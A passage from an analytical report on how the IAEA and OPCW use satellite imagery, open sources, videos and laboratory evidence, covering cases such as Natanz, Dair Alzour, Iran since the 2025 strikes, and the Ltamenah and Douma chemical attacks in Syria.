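The guidelines can also protect witnesses from the people documenting their experiences. Eurojust's *Civil society organisations briefed on guidelines for documenting core international crimes* (2022) describes a meeting of more than a hundred civil-society experts. A main topic was how to take first accounts without over-documenting or retraumatizing people. If five groups interview the same survivor, she has to relive the attack five times, and a defense lawyer can compare the five accounts for inconsistencies. Copying a public video carries no such risk, so it makes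 sense to have stricter rules for interviews than for downloads.

Protecting sources is difficult because the details that strengthen a chain of custody can also identify a witness. A record of who filmed a clip, where and when is useful to a court, but it can also help a security service find that person. Platforms that strip this information weaken the evidence but may protect the person who posted it. Investigators can restrict access to names and store them separately, but they can't always promise secrecy, because the defense in a criminal trial may be entitled to know the source.

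The truck driver may be safest if the analyst saves his public post and never contacts him. She would then have no record of what happened to the clip before he posted it, so she would have to rely on the railway line, the shadows and other sources to show that it is genuine.

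## Commercial satellite imagery and open sources at the IAEA

Satellite images usually have a better custody record than videos from social media. The IAEA can buy an image directly from the company whose satellite took it, so the place and time are rarely in doubt and there is no witness to protect. Interpreting the image is harder, because the camera is hundreds of kilometers overhead and most of the activity that matters in a nuclear inquiry happens indoors.

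### Resolution and revisit time

The sharpness of an image depends mainly on its ground sample distance, the width of ground each pixel covers. At 10 m per pixel, a car fills about 8 percent of one pixel and is invisible. At 30 cm per pixel, it fills about 90 pixels, and a standard cylinder for shipping enriched uranium, about 2 m long and 75 cm wide, measures roughly seven pixels by two and a half. An analyst can count such cylinders in a yard but can't tell whether they are full.

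Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, describes how slowly public satellite images became sharp enough for verification. The US government's Landsat-1, launched in 1972, had a resolution of 80 m, which was of little use for this purpose. The turning point for the IAEA was Ikonos, a commercial satellite launched in 1999 with pixels smaller than a meter. In *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs*, IAEA analysts Lafitte, Johnson and colleagues (2021) add that pixels below 50 cm let them measure heights and volumes and tell cars, containers and cylinders apart. They put the limit for satellite resolution at about 15 cm because of water in the atmosphere.

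Revisit time, the interval between images of the same place, matters as much as sharpness if the evidence can be moved. Planet, a US company with more than 180 satellites in 2021, advertised an average of seven passes a day over a single location. Suppose a crew needs two hours to load a truck. One image taken at a random time of day has a 1 in 12 chance (about 8 percent) of catching them. Seven independent images have a 1 − (11/12)^7 chance, or about 46 percent. The real chance is lower for ordinary cameras because they need daylight and clear skies, and the crew can choose when to work. Pabian cites a 2006 article in a Chinese military journal that recommended learning the intervals at which satellites take pictures.

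The more frequent satellite images are less detailed. Lafitte and colleagues use Planet's daily images to follow activity at a site and check them against sharper images to avoid misreading them.

### Heat, radar and change over time

Ordinary optical cameras record reflected sunlight. Other sensors record things that a sharper photograph would not reveal.

| Sensor | What it can show at a nuclear site | Main limits |
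|---|---|---|
| Optical, under 50 cm | Buildings, vehicles, containers, steam plumes | Needs daylight and clear sky; shows only the outside |
| Near infrared | Plants damaged by gas or pollution, damp on the roof of a disused workshop | Indirect evidence with many innocent causes |
| Short-wave infrared | Pond water, mine waste, types of soil and rock | Coarser than optical, 3.7 m on the satellite WorldView-3 |
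| Thermal infrared | Waste heat from a running plant | Very coarse, about 100 m on Landsat 8 |
| Radar | Metal objects, fences and ground movement, at night and through cloud | Hard to interpret; often needs an optical image to explain a change |

Lafitte and colleagues consider heat the most relevant sign of industrial activity, but a thermal image is often too coarse to show which machine is running. At Yongbyon in North Korea, Landsat images revealed a warm spot at a uranium enrichment plant. Analysts then found two banks of cooling units there in sharper optical images. They could not tell from the thermal data whether one bank or both were running. Pabian points to a winter image with white patches of frozen vapor beside each bank, which suggests that both were. Analysts can look for cooling equipment at data centers in the same way.

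Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echo. If a satellite passes twice along almost the same path, analysts can compare the phase of the two echoes, meaning the point in the wave's cycle at which each returns:

phase change = 4π × ground movement / wavelength

The phase shift equals 4π times the ground's movement along the line of sight, divided by the wavelength. The factor is 4π rather than 2π because the wave travels the extra distance twice. At a wavelength of 3.1 cm, a 5 mm movement shifts the phase by about 116 degrees, nearly a third of a cycle. Analysts can therefore detect the ground sinking slightly over a new tunnel, but they can't tell from that alone what somebody is building in it.

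Most safeguards work with images is change detection, which means comparing each pixel or object in one image with its counterpart in another. A new season or a different camera angle also changes pixels, so analysts first correct the images for such differences. A long series of images is much more useful than a pair because analysts can tell from it whether ten trucks at a gate are unusual or are there every week.

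Analysts can also use archived images to date construction. If a building is absent in one image and present in the next, construction began between the two dates. Pabian calls the last date without the building a "negation date". Even a blurred image can provide this date, because the analyst only needs to see that a large building is not there.

### Roofs, tunnels and cloud

States have hidden nuclear sites from aircraft and satellites since the Cold War. According to Pabian, China put many of its second-generation nuclear weapons facilities in or near the Sichuan basin, which low cloud usually covers. Iraq buried about 1.5 km of power line to its enrichment site at Tarmiya so that analysts would not see high-voltage cables leading to a date-palm grove. Radar can now image sites through cloud, but buried cables are still hard to find.

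A roof hides the equipment in a building but rarely everything the equipment needs. Enrichment plants need electricity and cooling, and their staff need roads and parking. Analysts look for these features, so a state can mislead them by disguising a substation as a workshop.

To assess tunnels, analysts have to rely on entrances, traffic and heaps of excavated rock. Iran has been digging for years at Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, or Pickaxe Mountain, about 2 km south of its Natanz enrichment site. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, argues in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that the tunnels are nearly complete, citing vehicles and a shift in the rock heap. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another US research group, examined six years of images and, Iran International reports, found more road activity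 in 2026 than ever before, but also signs that the site may not yet be able to enrich uranium.

Neither group can see inside, and tunnel work often has several plausible explanations. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* suggests two possible reasons why Iran modified the entrances of another tunnel complex near Natanz, which dates from 2007: to protect them from attack, or to make an IAEA inspection harder. More images of the same earthworks would not show which reason is correct.

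### Misreadings and professional standards

In 1998 a magazine published a satellite image of a livestock pen, which it claimed was India's nuclear test site. In 2013 a former CIA analyst found a "mystery complex" in China on Google Earth, and the story spread until a blogger who knew the area explained that it was a new industrial park. Pabian's report describes both cases, along with a suspected centrifuge plant in northeast Syria that turned out to be a cotton-spinning mill. A German journalist helped establish this by interviewing the chief engineer who had built the mill.

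These errors all occur because ordinary buildings can have the same visible features as nuclear facilities. Pabian compares early images of a reactor at Arak in Iran with those of a hotel in Shiraz, and both show a large round concrete foundation. Far more hotels, tanks and silos exist than secret reactors, so a round foundation alone is very weak evidence of a reactor.

Trained analysts therefore look for a combination of features that a particular process requires. A coal plant and a nuclear plant both have generator halls, cooling systems and power lines, but only the coal plant has black fuel piles and conveyors. Pabian also recommends that analysts label their conclusions "suspect" for low confidence, "possible" for medium and "probable" for higher. Readers will take a conclusion without such a label as certain.

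Analysts outside government work with fewer checks than government analysts. In *Raising standards*, a 2019 article in Jane's Intelligence Review, Puccioni and Ashdown explain that intelligence services train analysts for months and generally require a second person to check their work before release. Outside government, few people are qualified to review an analysis, and rival organizations may not want to help each other. Former government analysts who spot an error in a public analysis may be unable to correct it because they have signed secrecy agreements.

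Practitioners at a workshop in Boulder, Colorado, in July 2019 proposed a professional association with peer review across organizations, formal accreditation and a university curriculum. The workshop's moderator, Subramaniam Vincent, thought a code of ethics might have to wait until the field had more experience. Accreditation would help editors who cannot judge an image themselves. It could also exclude people like the blogger and the journalist, whose local knowledge and interview did more to correct some of these mistakes than a certificate would have.

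Publishing even a correct analysis can also prompt a state to hide the evidence. In 2013, Western media reported that images showed warm water flowing from a North Korean reactor, a sign that it was running. North Korea then tried to hide the pipe carrying the water.

### The IAEA's own analysts

The IAEA set up its Satellite Imagery Analysis Unit in 2001 so that it would not have to rely on governments to interpret images. By 2016, its State Infrastructure Analysis Section handled imagery work. *Completing the picture* (Quevenco, 2016) lists the analysts' main tasks as checking states' declarations, helping to plan inspections, monitoring known sites and looking for undeclared ones. They also draw site plans. For North Korea, where the agency cannot inspect, they keep a detailed plan up to date in case inspectors return.

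The IAEA acquired 556 satellite images in 2017, 1,951 in 2019 and 1,768 in 2023, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The 2023 total averages fewer than five images a day for the whole world, while Planet alone advertised seven passes a day over one place. Money and analysts' time now limit the agency more than the number of satellites does. Lafitte and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the IAEA could neither afford nor manage the coming flow of images with its existing resources.

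One proposal is to use machine learning to pick out the images most worth an analyst's attention and to flag changes. Analysts used to examine every image, including the land around the site, and sometimes found something relevant that nobody had asked them to look for. The agency could lose such finds if software directs analysts to one building, unless somebody plans for this. Training the software is also difficult because there are few known examples of secret nuclear plants and experts have to label the images by hand.

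A separate group, the State Factor Analysis Section, handles written and other open sources. Its Open-Source Information System continuously collects material from the web, which analysts review, tag and annotate before adding it to a library. Scientific papers are particularly useful because published work on a nuclear process that the researchers' government has not declared gives the agency a reason to ask about it. According to Parada and colleagues, the IAEA has tested software that ranks new documents by relevance and sorts them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. They suggest adding a language model that retrieves passages from the library before answering, since a model that relies only on its training can invent facts. An analyst can then check the answer against the passages.

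### Natanz in 2002

The Natanz case began in August 2002, when an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told a press conference that Iran had built secret nuclear facilities, including a site at Natanz for producing nuclear fuel. Only some of the group's information later proved accurate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security published commercial satellite images of the Natanz site and identified it as a probable centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and saw centrifuges.

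The images confirmed that a very large complex stood where the exiles said it did. They also showed the main halls, which Iran was building underground, before Iran covered them with earth. Images taken afterward would have shown far less, so the archive was valuable. The images supported the inference that Natanz was an enrichment plant, but the inspectors' visit proved it.

Pictures of construction also did not prove a breach, because under the arrangements then in force, Iran normally had to submit design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) contrasts this with the later rule, which requires notice as soon as the state decides to build. The same image can therefore show a violation under the later rule but lawful secrecy under the earlier one. The breaches that mattered in Iran's case at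 the time were its failures to declare nuclear material and activities.

### Dair Alzour

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in Syria's eastern desert, in September 2007. Commercial satellites had been able to photograph the building for years, but no outside group had publicly identified it as a reactor. According to Pabian, this was because Syria had put most of the building below ground, buried its water and power connections and kept visible security to a minimum. A false exterior also made it resemble the Byzantine fortresses along the same stretch of the Euphrates.

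Images were more useful after the bombing, when analysts knew where to look. Archived images with a resolution of only 80 to 250 m showed that construction had begun around late July 2001. The IAEA also studied images of three other Syrian sites allegedly linked to the building. In November 2008 it reported that these sites had been landscaped and large containers removed shortly after it asked to visit. This was suspicious, but the images did not show what the containers held.

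Inspectors visited Dair Alzour in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins. They found particles of processed uranium that did not match Syria's declared material. Syria said the destroyed building had been a non-nuclear military site and attributed the uranium to Israeli missiles. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" an undeclared reactor, and the Board found Syria in noncompliance the following month. Imagery corroborated the building's size and its access to cooling water. The evidence that it was nuclear came mainly from the samples and from other governments' intelligence, which included photographs taken inside it.

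The IAEA continued to press for access, and in 2024 it took samples at three sites allegedly connected to Dair Alzour. In September 2025 it reported finding many particles of chemically processed natural uranium at one of them. Syria's new government, which had replaced the Assad regime, said it had no information that could explain the particles. The finding, which satellite imagery could not have provided, strengthens the case for a wider undeclared program.

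### Iran since the June 2025 strikes

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. It later regained access to undamaged sites, but not to any damaged ones.

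*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the IAEA Director General's report of 27 February, describes step by step how the agency used one set of images from early 2026 in a State evaluation. A State evaluation is the agency's continuing assessment of everything it knows about a country's nuclear program.

Analysts noticed regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The images alone would not have shown why this mattered, but the agency knew from its earlier work that Iran had stored uranium there enriched up to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. It wrote to Iran on 6 February, described the traffic, and asked for access as soon as possible to check the tunnels' design and count the material.

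Iran replied the same day that normal safeguards were untenable in the circumstances and that the tunnels had been illegally attacked. The agency's summary of the reply contains no explanation for the vehicles. Three weeks later the Director General described the exchange in his report to the Board, which was copied to the Security Council. He also reported that images showed activity at the bombed enrichment sites of Natanz and Fordow, and that the agency could not confirm its nature or purpose without access.

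The agency used the images as a lead throughout this exchange. They gave it a specific question to ask and made the refusal easier for the Board to assess, but the report's main conclusion did not depend on them. The agency's goal is to check uranium of this kind within a month, and it had been unable to do so since the previous June, so it would have been unable to rule out diversion even without the images.

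After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, the agency used images to assess visible damage. Images are much better suited to this task, since a clear one can come close to proving whether a large building is still standing. By 3 March the agency had seen damage to the entrance buildings of the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran reported an attack on its heavy-water plant at Khondab on 27 March, and two days later the agency saw severe damage there, which corroborated Iran's account.

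Satellite images have helped little in finding Iran's enriched uranium. Before the first strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. That is little enough for a few ordinary trucks to carry. In June 2026 the IAEA said it could provide no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's stockpile.

The new enrichment plant at Isfahan shows the same limit. Iran has told the agency that the plant exists and was attacked, but the agency still does not know precisely where it is. Weiss (2026) writes in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, an account of the Director General's report of 13 November 2026, that diplomats suspect the plant is in the tunnels.

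The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In its November report, the agency said inspectors had still seen only the Bushehr power plant in recent months and repeated that it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian account of the report, correctly stresses that this does not prove diversion. Satellite images of a tunnel entrance, whether busy or quiet, would not provide the missing verification.

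### Information from governments and exile groups

Under the IAEA's founding statute, member states should give the agency information they judge helpful. Parada and colleagues note that several investigations of undeclared nuclear work began with third-party information. The agency may check such information against safeguards data, or use only what Mohamed ElBaradei, a former Director General, called "google searches and common sense".

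In a June 2024 response published by its state news agency, IRNA (2024), Iran rejected the IAEA's account of a former uranium plant at Varamin, saying it was based on fabricated documents. It also objected that the agency had relied on a single poor-quality satellite image to conclude that containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, when thousands of similar containers were in transit. A year later, in a note that the IAEA circulated, Iran called the use of unverified open sources and foreign intelligence incompatible with the agency's impartiality.

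The objection has some force for the journey between the two sites. If the agency had only one image of common-looking containers, that image would be its only proof of the link. The objection is much weaker for Turquzabad itself. *Iran Defies the IAEA* (2020) reports that the agency detected processed uranium particles at an undeclared location, which media reports identified as a warehouse in Tehran. A false document could send inspectors to the wrong warehouse, but the objection would defeat this finding only if somebody had planted the particles.

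Each new claim needs its own check, even when the source has been right before. In 2015, the exile group that had disclosed the existence of Natanz alleged that Iran had a secret underground enrichment plant, "Lavizan 3", in Tehran. Outside researchers found that the site was most likely a center for making identity cards. One of them traced it through the GPS track of a European technician who had visited, and another found that the group's photograph of the supposed plant came from a company brochure.

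Selective information is harder to deal with than forgery, because every item may be true. A government with many satellites and spies can report on a rival and stay silent about an ally. The IAEA can verify the information it receives, but doing so does not reveal what the government left out. Buying its own satellite images and searching open sources reduces, but does not eliminate, the agency's dependence on what governments choose to share.

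A lead can also have consequences before anyone proves it. If the agency asks for access and the state refuses, the refusal may itself breach the state's duty to cooperate. The Board's 2025 finding against Iran concerned Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. States therefore have a legitimate interest in how the agency checks a lead before requesting access, even if they have no right to know the source.

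### Dependence on commercial suppliers

Companies that sell satellite images operate under national laws. According to Puccioni and Ashdown, governments can limit how sharp the images are, which areas they may show, and who may buy them. By 2019, companies in eight countries, including China, France, South Korea and the United States, together operated nearly 50 high-resolution satellites, which made it harder for any one government to control the supply.

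A government can still cut off a particular customer at short notice. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to a US government system that supplied images from the American company Maxar. Other buyers could still obtain the images, but Ukraine lost a source it relied on during a war. The IAEA's position is different because it buys its own images from several suppliers. Its reports on the March 2026 strikes show that it obtained usable images of Natanz and Khondab within days.

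Suppliers also sometimes donate images. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, the IAEA acquired 157 images of the country by the end of May, 130 of them donated through a crisis service. But an agency investigating a powerful state can't count on that state's companies to donate images.

Delay would harm some uses more than others. An image that arrives two weeks late can still show that a state demolished a building, but it is useless for deciding whether to send inspectors after a truck. Withholding images also leaves a gap in the series that a state could exploit, particularly if it knew about the restriction in advance.

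Parada and colleagues warn that states could use AI to forge satellite images, either to hide their own activities or to incriminate a rival. Buying images from companies in different countries helps with both forgery and restrictions. A forger who altered one company's picture of a site would also have to alter the other company's picture, with shadows that match the different time of day when it was taken.

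## Digital evidence in the OPCW's Syria investigations

Satellite images gave the OPCW's investigators useful views of Syrian airbases but could not show what a bomb had contained. The investigators needed pieces of the bomb, soil from the crater and witnesses to establish that, and they could seldom reach the site. Local people collected the pieces and often filmed themselves doing it. These videos mattered most as a substitute for the custody record that an inspector would normally have made.

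### Who investigates what

The Fact-Finding Mission, which the OPCW set up in 2014, determines whether anyone used a chemical weapon but does not identify who did. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the OPCW ran with the UN from 2015, could name those responsible. It attributed six attacks, four to the Syrian government and two to the Islamic State group, before Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted to make the organization's own secretariat responsible for attributing attacks, and the Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later.

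The Team can investigate an attack only if the Mission has found that someone used or probably used a chemical weapon and the Mechanism did not determine who. By June 2019, the Mission had found use or probable use in 39 incidents. The OPCW removed the six that the Mechanism had resolved, which left 33, and put nine of those on a provisional list. It chose the nine partly by the number of casualties, the type of chemical, and the amount and apparent reliability of the existing material, including open-source information "available for lead purposes". Choosing incidents this way saves effort but favors attacks that somebody filmed.

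By January 2026 the Team had published five reports. It blamed Syrian government forces in four of them, and in the other it blamed the Islamic State group for a 2015 attack on the town of Marea.

Dividing the work this way is slow. A chlorine attack hit the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, the Mission reported on it in January 2022, and the Team started its own inquiry in March 2024. By then some witnesses struggled to remember details.

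### In-house work and outside specialists

The Team's staff search open sources, save what they find, interview witnesses and keep the files on a network with no outside connection. They also check videos and photographs using geolocation and metadata. They rely on outside specialists for most technical measurements. In its first case, which covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, the Team requested satellite images and analysis of them, and a specialized institute geolocated the videos. Other specialists assessed bomb fragments, craters, weather and symptoms, and OPCW-accredited laboratories tested the samples.

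The Kafr Zeita inquiry similarly drew on outside experts. OPCW (2026) lists nine independent experts and specialists, including one for geolocation and open-source research and two military experts who supplemented the Team's own analysts. The secretariat apparently has enough staff to find and sort digital evidence, but it buys or requests much of the analysis that an accused state is likely to dispute. Outside experts add some independence, but the Team does not name most of them, so a skeptical reader cannot check their record.

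Witnesses said that in one of the Ltamenah attacks, on 25 March 2017, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of an underground hospital. Nobody had measured the hole at the time. An outside forensic institute built a 3D model of the surroundings, matched it to the perspective of the photographs, and estimated that the hole was about 60 cm across and certainly no less than 50 cm. The cylinder was about 38 cm wide, so it could have passed through. A hole too small for the cylinder would have contradicted the witnesses' account, but the estimate does not prove that account because many other objects could also have passed through.

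The institute then had three examiners separately compare the cylinder filmed inside the hospital with the one filmed outside. They relied mainly on dents, dirt and discoloration, which are hard to duplicate by accident, and agreed that it was "extremely more probable" that the two were the same. A video said to show the helicopter attack was less useful because, although it fitted the other evidence, the Team could not confirm it independently.

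The Team cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence. In the Ltamenah inquiry it received help from 16 governments and approached groups such as Human Rights Watch, the Syrian Archive and the Syria Civil Defence, a rescue organization also known as the White Helmets. It does not pay such groups for putting it in touch with witnesses, and it requires them to ensure that nobody has pressured those witnesses.

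### Identifying the Ltamenah bomb

The attacks on Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017 involved sarin. After the second, the local outlet SMART TV filmed debris near the crater, and other videos showed rescue workers collecting evidence. The footage attracted little attention at first. Five days after the 30 March attack, a sarin attack on nearby Khan Shaykhun killed dozens of people, and investigators and journalists concentrated on the Khan Shaykhun attack.

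Bellingcat began investigating the Ltamenah attack only in October 2017, prompted by the OPCW director-general's statement to the news agency AFP that samples from the attack contained sarin. Bellingcat's *The Open Source Hunt for Syria's Favourite Sarin Bomb* describes what followed.

A round metal cap in the SMART TV video looked like one from the Khan Shaykhun crater. Bellingcat overlaid the two images and found the visible hole in the same position on both. This showed that the caps might have the same design, but not that they were the same size. In early November the Mission published photographs and measurements of the Ltamenah debris, and the dimensions matched too. The Mechanism had already described the Khan Shaykhun cap as "uniquely consistent with a Syrian chemical aerial bomb".

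Bellingcat had not yet identified the bomb that the tail from Ltamenah came from. On 2 November, Russian officials defending Syria at a press conference showed a diagram of two Syrian chemical bombs, the M4000 and the MYM6000. The tail's fins stopped at the outer ring, as on the M4000, and its estimated width was close to the 460 mm marked on the diagram. That month, Bellingcat published its conclusion that the tail came from an M4000. The diagram was good evidence because Russia was arguing for the opposite conclusion and had no reason to invent a match.

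In September 2019 a reader sent Bellingcat a video from April 2013 of what looked like a complete M4000. Bellingcat used the filling cap as a ruler. The caps from the attacks were 107 mm wide, and a bomb 4.3 times as wide as its cap measures

4.3 × 107 mm ≈ 460 mm

Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs events from images, made its own 3D model and got the same width. The match supports Bellingcat's measurement but not the assumption that the bomb in the video had a 107 mm cap, because both groups relied on that assumption.

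### What the Team added

The Team named the same bomb in April 2020, but it had evidence that Bellingcat lacked, including the fragments themselves. The Mission had received a nose fragment from the 24 March attack in February 2018, almost 11 months after the explosion. The Team traced where the fragment had been using geolocated videos, OPCW records and interviews in which it asked witnesses about the footage. Without this link, the fragment could have come from any crater, so the videos came close to proving its origin. The Team set aside a second fragment because its origin was uncertain and its custody record was incomplete.

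A specialized institute compared the nose fragment with drawings of Syrian bombs and judged that it was "likely" part of an M4000. For another fragment, the experts found only a "realistic possibility". Bellingcat, by contrast, called the debris a "perfect match". The more cautious official wording lets readers judge how strong each piece of evidence is.

The strongest evidence came from inside the debris from the 30 March attack. Specialists opened two filling plugs that were still intact and found chemicals typical of sarin made by Syria's method, in which workers mix the final ingredients inside the bomb. The OPCW also held samples of Syria's main sarin precursor from the stockpile it had declared. A laboratory made sarin from two of these samples, and the by-products strongly resembled those in the Ltamenah debris. An outside group working from videos could not have done these tests.

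Because the type of bomb and its contents do not show who dropped it, the Team relied on flight data, witnesses and a network of spotters who warned people in opposition areas about approaching aircraft. According to one set of records, a Syrian Su-22 jet left Shayrat airbase at 5:36 on 30 March and was back at 6:03. Ltamenah is about 95 km away, so the jet would have covered 190 km in 27 minutes, at an average of about 420 km/h, which is easy for a jet. Even at 900 km/h, the flight back would have taken more than six minutes, so the bomb must have fallen slightly before 6:00. This is compatible with the witnesses' estimate of approximately 6:00.

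Bellingcat presented the Team's report as confirmation of its own work, but the Team did not credit Bellingcat. An annex names 16 organizations that the Team approached. Bellingcat is not among them, though the list omits any that did not agree to be named. The Team attributed what it knew about the M4000 to governments and unspecified public sources. Those sources could include Bellingcat's articles, but it is unclear from the published record whether the articles helped.

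The two identifications only partly support each other, because Bellingcat took its measurements from the OPCW's photographs and tables. Their agreement makes it less likely that either organisation misidentified the fragments. But it is not evidence that the fragments came from the crater, since both identifications would be wrong if somebody had planted them.

Readers can check Bellingcat's comparison themselves, but only member states can see the confidential annex with the Team's full sarin analysis. Independent chemists therefore have to trust the summary.

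### Could someone have staged the attack?

Syria's government claimed that armed groups staged chemical attacks to blame it. The Team treated this as a hypothesis to test. It conceded that a skilled person with the right amount of explosive could have made craters like those at Ltamenah, so the craters alone could not establish whether the attacks there were staged.

The physical evidence counted against the possibility that somebody had blown up an empty M4000 on the ground and added chemicals later. The fuze from 30 March showed signs of having worked normally on impact, without the damage that an extra explosive charge would cause. The chemicals were inside parts that nobody appeared to have opened, and one part contained grease of the kind a bomb's mixing paddle would need.

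Another possibility was that a group had salvaged contaminated fragments from an old Syrian test range. The Team identified one range where the army had tested sarin weapons, most recently in 2009. Armed groups had come near it, but the Team could not confirm that they ever took it over. The Team also learned that Syria had tested the M4000 there with sulfur mustard, not sarin. A video from 30 March shows two of the fragments free of corrosion, which would be unusual for metal left outdoors for eight years, and images from July show them corroded.

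The Team also pointed out that hardly anyone publicized the attack of 24 March, which would be strange if someone had put great effort into faking it. This argument is weaker than the physical evidence, since a staged attack can go wrong and get little publicity. The Team was more cautious about Syria's refusal to cooperate and drew no inference from it.

Syria and Russia also objected that people hostile to the government had collected the samples. The OPCW replied that in a war one side nearly always reaches the site before any independent body can. If collection by one side were enough to disqualify evidence, a state could defeat an investigation by keeping inspectors out. The Team gave a better answer when it accepted the nose fragment and rejected its companion item, because it judged each item by what it could show about it.

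### The dispute over Bellingcat's independence

Russian officials have accused Bellingcat of working with Western intelligence services, and in 2022 Russia banned it as an "undesirable" organization. Other critics point to its funding, which has included grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, a private foundation that the US Congress finances. Bellingcat denies working for intelligence services and says it takes no money directly from national governments. The foundation's grants comply with that rule but raise a fair question about indirect influence.

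Funding could affect which cases a group investigates, how it analyzes them and how it describes the results. It could hardly have affected the measurements in the Ltamenah case. The OPCW published the cap's dimensions and Russia published the diagram, so anyone who doubts that the bomb was an M4000 can check whether they match. Bellingcat also reported that a 2014 video appeared to show an M4000 refilled with solid explosive, which slightly supported the Syrian government's claim that it had converted some chemical bombs to conventional ones.

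A group's choice of cases is harder to check. Bellingcat writes that in early 2017 it was spending most of its time and resources on the downing of flight MH17, and that reports of chemical attacks in Syria had become almost commonplace. The deaths and shocking footage at Khan Shaykhun drew its attention back to them. These are ordinary editorial reasons, but a group that mostly investigates Russia and its allies can leave an official body with one-sided leads even if every finding is correct, as can a government that reports only on its rivals. The body should therefore also look for leads from other sources.

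Bellingcat's conclusions also sometimes go further than its own evidence. Matching the debris to a Syrian bomb did not rule out that rebels had found one, particularly as videos from 2013 and 2014 showed M4000s on the ground. When Bellingcat dismissed that explanation as "completely absurd", it relied heavily on the Team's laboratory work.

### Khan Shaykhun and Douma

The Mission never reached Khan Shaykhun because the journey was too dangerous. It interviewed survivors and medical staff outside Syria and obtained blood, tissue and soil samples. Syria's government separately supplied samples from the town, and laboratories found sarin in those as well. These results were valuable corroboration because the government had the most to lose from them. The Mission concluded in June 2017 that people had been exposed to sarin or a similar substance, and in October the Mechanism held the Syrian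 government responsible.

The Mission reached the site in Douma, a suburb of Damascus, about two weeks after the attack of 7 April 2018, when Syrian and Russian forces controlled the area. It took samples in the two buildings where yellow gas cylinders had landed but could not examine the bodies. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon.

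Douma nevertheless became the more contested of the two cases, largely because chlorine is harder to identify and trace than sarin. Sarin has no ordinary civilian use, and its impurities can indicate the production method. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that disperses quickly and leaves compounds with many possible sources. The Team acknowledged in its Ltamenah report that no single chemical proves that chlorine gas was present or shows where it came from. Investigators therefore have to look for patterns. At the Ltamenah hospital, for example, soil near the cylinders contained more chloride than soil 50 or 150 m away.

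Getting inspectors to a site does not guarantee a clear result. A sealed bomb part that reaches a laboratory months after an attack can provide more evidence of sarin use than a prompt site visit can provide of chlorine use.

### The challenge from within the OPCW

In May 2019 a group of British academics published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had worked in Douma. He thought it more likely that someone had placed the two cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. Later that year WikiLeaks published internal emails and documents. In one email, a second inspector complained that managers had distorted the evidence while editing an interim report. According to minutes of a 2018 meeting, outside toxicologists doubted whether chlorine could explain the victims' symptoms.

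Russia and Syria used the leaks to support their claim that the White Helmets had staged the attack. Critics without ties to either government also took the leaks seriously. José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, helped found the Berlin Group 21, which called for a transparent hearing of the inspectors' concerns. The group later published a critical review of the Team's report on Douma.

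The OPCW's replies concerned the inspectors' standing and the Mission's mandate. An inquiry in February 2020 found that both men had breached confidentiality, and the director-general said that they had played limited roles and lacked access to much of the later evidence. Their limited roles and access could explain a mistake, but don't show that they made one. The OPCW also said that Henderson's assessment pointed toward attribution, which was outside the Mission's remit. That was a poor reason not to explain the technical disagreement publicly, because whether a cylinder fell from the sky also bears on whether there was an attack.

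The Team had the authority to address the question. OPCW (2023) describes how the Team reviewed the Mission's expert reports, asked laboratories to search their existing data for particular chemicals, and commissioned new analyses. The Team dropped test cylinders, simulated trajectories and modeled how gas would spread through the building. It also examined other ways of delivering the cylinders and whether the chemical data supported staging. It pursued scenarios that Syria and other states had suggested, but found no concrete information to support them.

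The Team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped both cylinders. One ruptured on a roof without fully passing through it and quickly released chlorine into the building below, killing 43 people whom the Team could name. The other broke through the roof of an empty building and leaked slowly, and the first people to arrive were mildly affected. This account helps to answer the doubts about toxicology, because people can often escape from chlorine but have little time to do so when a very high concentration builds up rapidly.

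These tests make the finding much stronger than it was in 2019, and Henderson's leaked assessment is not enough to overturn them. However, Syria refused to let the Team visit Douma, so the Team had to rely on samples and images that others had collected. The OPCW also let the dispute run for nearly four years before publishing a detailed technical answer. If the OPCW had published the dissenting assessment in 2019 with the reasons for rejecting it, the leak would have revealed little new information.

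### Kafr Zeita and access after Assad

The evidence in the Team's reports of January 2023 and January 2026 compares as follows.

| | Douma (2023) | Kafr Zeita (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of attack | 7 April 2018 | 1 October 2016 |
| Files reviewed | Over 19,000 | Over 15,600 |
| Witness statements | 66 | 53 |
| Samples considered | 70 | 13 |
| Named victims | 43 killed | 35 injured |
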